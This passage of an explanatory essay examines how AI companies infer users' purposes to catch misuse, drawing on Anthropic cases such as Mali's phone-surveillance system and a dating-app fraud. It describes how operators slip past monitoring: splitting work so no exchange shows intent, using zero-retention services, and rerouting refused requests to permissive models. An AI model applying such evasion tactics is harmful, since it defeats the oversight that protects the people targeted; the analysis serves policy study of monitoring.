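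Internal documents can make a user's purpose much easier to detect. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write to suppliers about goods with both civilian and military uses. One order was for German-made magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields, supposedly for biomedical work. Anthropic noted that each request for a quote or a supplier's details seemed "individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings to a director that described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic therefore had the buyer's own explanation, while a supplier who received only the emails would have had to look for red flags.

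In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Much of the code would look the same in a lawful system, since police in many countries lawfully intercept calls. But the consultant told Claude to remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. That instruction was the evidence because, like Coscia's rule for cancelling only his large orders, it is hard to explain by a legitimate purpose.

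Scale mattered most in a fraud case where individual conversations revealed almost nothing. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches and charged users to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". A lawful companion service could produce the same flirtatious messages for customers who knew they were talking to a machine. This studio, however, told users that their matches were human, and its developer documents described how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers.

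Links between accounts can provide this wider view. Anthropic connected 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units that used the same central case-management system. It also found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to its platform. Such a tip is especially valuable because it does not depend on the conversations that Anthropic's own classifiers scan.

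In several cases Anthropic could act without determining the user's purpose. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins or build tools for doing so. Their projects had plausible medical aims, but the same methods could produce something harmful. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from a country where it does not offer the service. Location is objective and a company can often check it, but it is a poor proxy for purpose, since a rule based on location also excludes a student in the same country who wants help with an essay.

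Anthropic says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use biology, so a classifier cannot allow all the beneficial research and block all the harmful research. It wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons, most of them believing that their research was basic or defensive. If a monitor had asked these scientists what an experiment was for, most would have sincerely given the wrong answer.

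### Why the published cases mislead

All these operators got caught, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusually notable or new, so the cases are better evidence about careless operators than about careful ones. Suppose 100 groups misuse a model and 20 of them paste internal documents into it. If the company catches 18 of those 20 but only four of the other 80, documents will appear in 18 of its 22 cases, or 82%, even though only 20% of the groups pasted any.

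In biology, Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. A more capable operator can make each exchange look legitimate, or divide the work so that no single record shows its aim.

The cases also do not show how long operators usually last before a company notices them. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts and produced at least 300 false news stories, using a program he had named "fake_news_3.py". If someone that open about his purpose could produce so much, a low number of detected violations is weak evidence that violations are rare.

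But the cases do show that purpose can leave a trace, which undermines the strongest version of the enforcement objection. Large organisations need templates, manuals, reports to superiors and shared software. As they use AI for more of this work, they give the AI company more evidence of what the work is for. A lone stalker who wants one address, like the man in the first example, needs none of these, so monitoring is likely to work better against a surveillance bureau than against him, even though the bureau has far more resources.

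### When suspicion is enough to act

A company does not have to be sure of someone's purpose before it does anything. Anderljung and Hazell's weighing of misuse against good use also applies to a single flag, and acting on the flag is worthwhile when:

Odds of misuse > cost of acting against an innocent user ÷ harm prevented by acting against a guilty one

The election detector wrongly flags about 526 requests for every violation it correctly flags. Refusing every flagged request therefore makes sense only if stopping a violation prevents more than 526 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal causes. That might be true of instructions for sabotaging voting machines, but it is unlikely to be true of a persuasive letter. Closing the account would be even harder to justify, because an innocent user would lose much more.

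A company can warn a user on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban. The same is true of asking users about their purpose, as exporters ask buyers when they see a red flag. The user may lie, but the company can compare the answer with later requests.

Even a low error rate affects many accounts at the scale on which these companies work. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If only 1% of those bans were wrong, 14,500 accounts were closed by mistake in six months. The total includes bans for violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, so many of those decisions did not depend on anyone's purpose.

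Monitoring errors are most likely to harm people who have good reasons to ask about bad things. A woman who has escaped a violent partner may ask how someone could find her new address so that she can remove it from public records, and her question can closely resemble one he would ask. Crime writers, security staff and scholars of extremism have the same problem. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Treating the institution's name as proof of bad intent would have been wrong in most of these cases.

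### Privacy

The monitoring methods that are best at inferring purpose are also the most intrusive. To notice that someone has asked about the same woman for weeks, a company has to keep old conversations and connect them. To judge whether the interest is obsessive, an employee may have to read those conversations, including anything the user wrote about illness, money or marriage. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and requires them to keep what they read confidential. This reduces the risk of gossip and leaks, but users still lose some privacy, even though they have usually done nothing wrong.

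Some business customers arrange for their AI provider to keep no record of their conversations. A law firm or hospital has obvious reasons to want this. But in one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform that served virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable used such a service to hide the content of their work. Anthropic argues that access to advanced biological abilities should require at least some data retention. That is reasonable for a small set of dangerous abilities, but requiring it for all use would give up every customer's confidentiality to look for a very rare kind of misuse.

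Companies can study misuse in general without exposing so many individuals. Anthropic uses a tool called Insights, formerly Clio, to find patterns across millions of conversations while protecting users' privacy. A company can use such a tool to estimate base rates and decide where it needs a detector. To stop a particular person, though, someone has to connect a suspicious pattern to an account.

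Outside researchers could also check the companies' estimates. In spring 2026, Stanford, Oxford and the research group METR ran their own studies with Insights. Anthropic gave each a sample of about 250,000 conversations but left out its business customers and everyone who connects software directly to its models. A similar study of policy violations would be more informative if it included those customers, since the dating-app studio would not appear in a sample of ordinary chats.

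### Models that no company monitors

None of these layers applies when someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the files needed to run it) and uses it on a private computer. The developer does not receive the prompts, so it cannot see a pattern in them, and it has no account to close.

Mali's surveillance system already works this way. The consultant used Claude to design the software, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account interrupted the engineering without affecting the deployed system. The ban may have made later improvements slower or more expensive, but it could not protect people whose phones the system was already monitoring.

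Stricter monitoring can also push users elsewhere. The developer of the virologists' platform changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. If cautious users leave and careless ones stay, a growing share of the monitored company's remaining cases will contain obvious evidence of purpose. The company's detection rate could rise while total misuse stayed the same.

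Monitoring is still useful because many people will use whatever is most convenient, as the Florida man did. But private models limit what a monitoring requirement for AI companies can achieve. A spoofer who writes his program with a private model still has to send his orders to an exchange, which keeps a record of them. A former partner who uses one to find a woman's address may leave no evidence that anyone else can see until he contacts her or arrives at her home.
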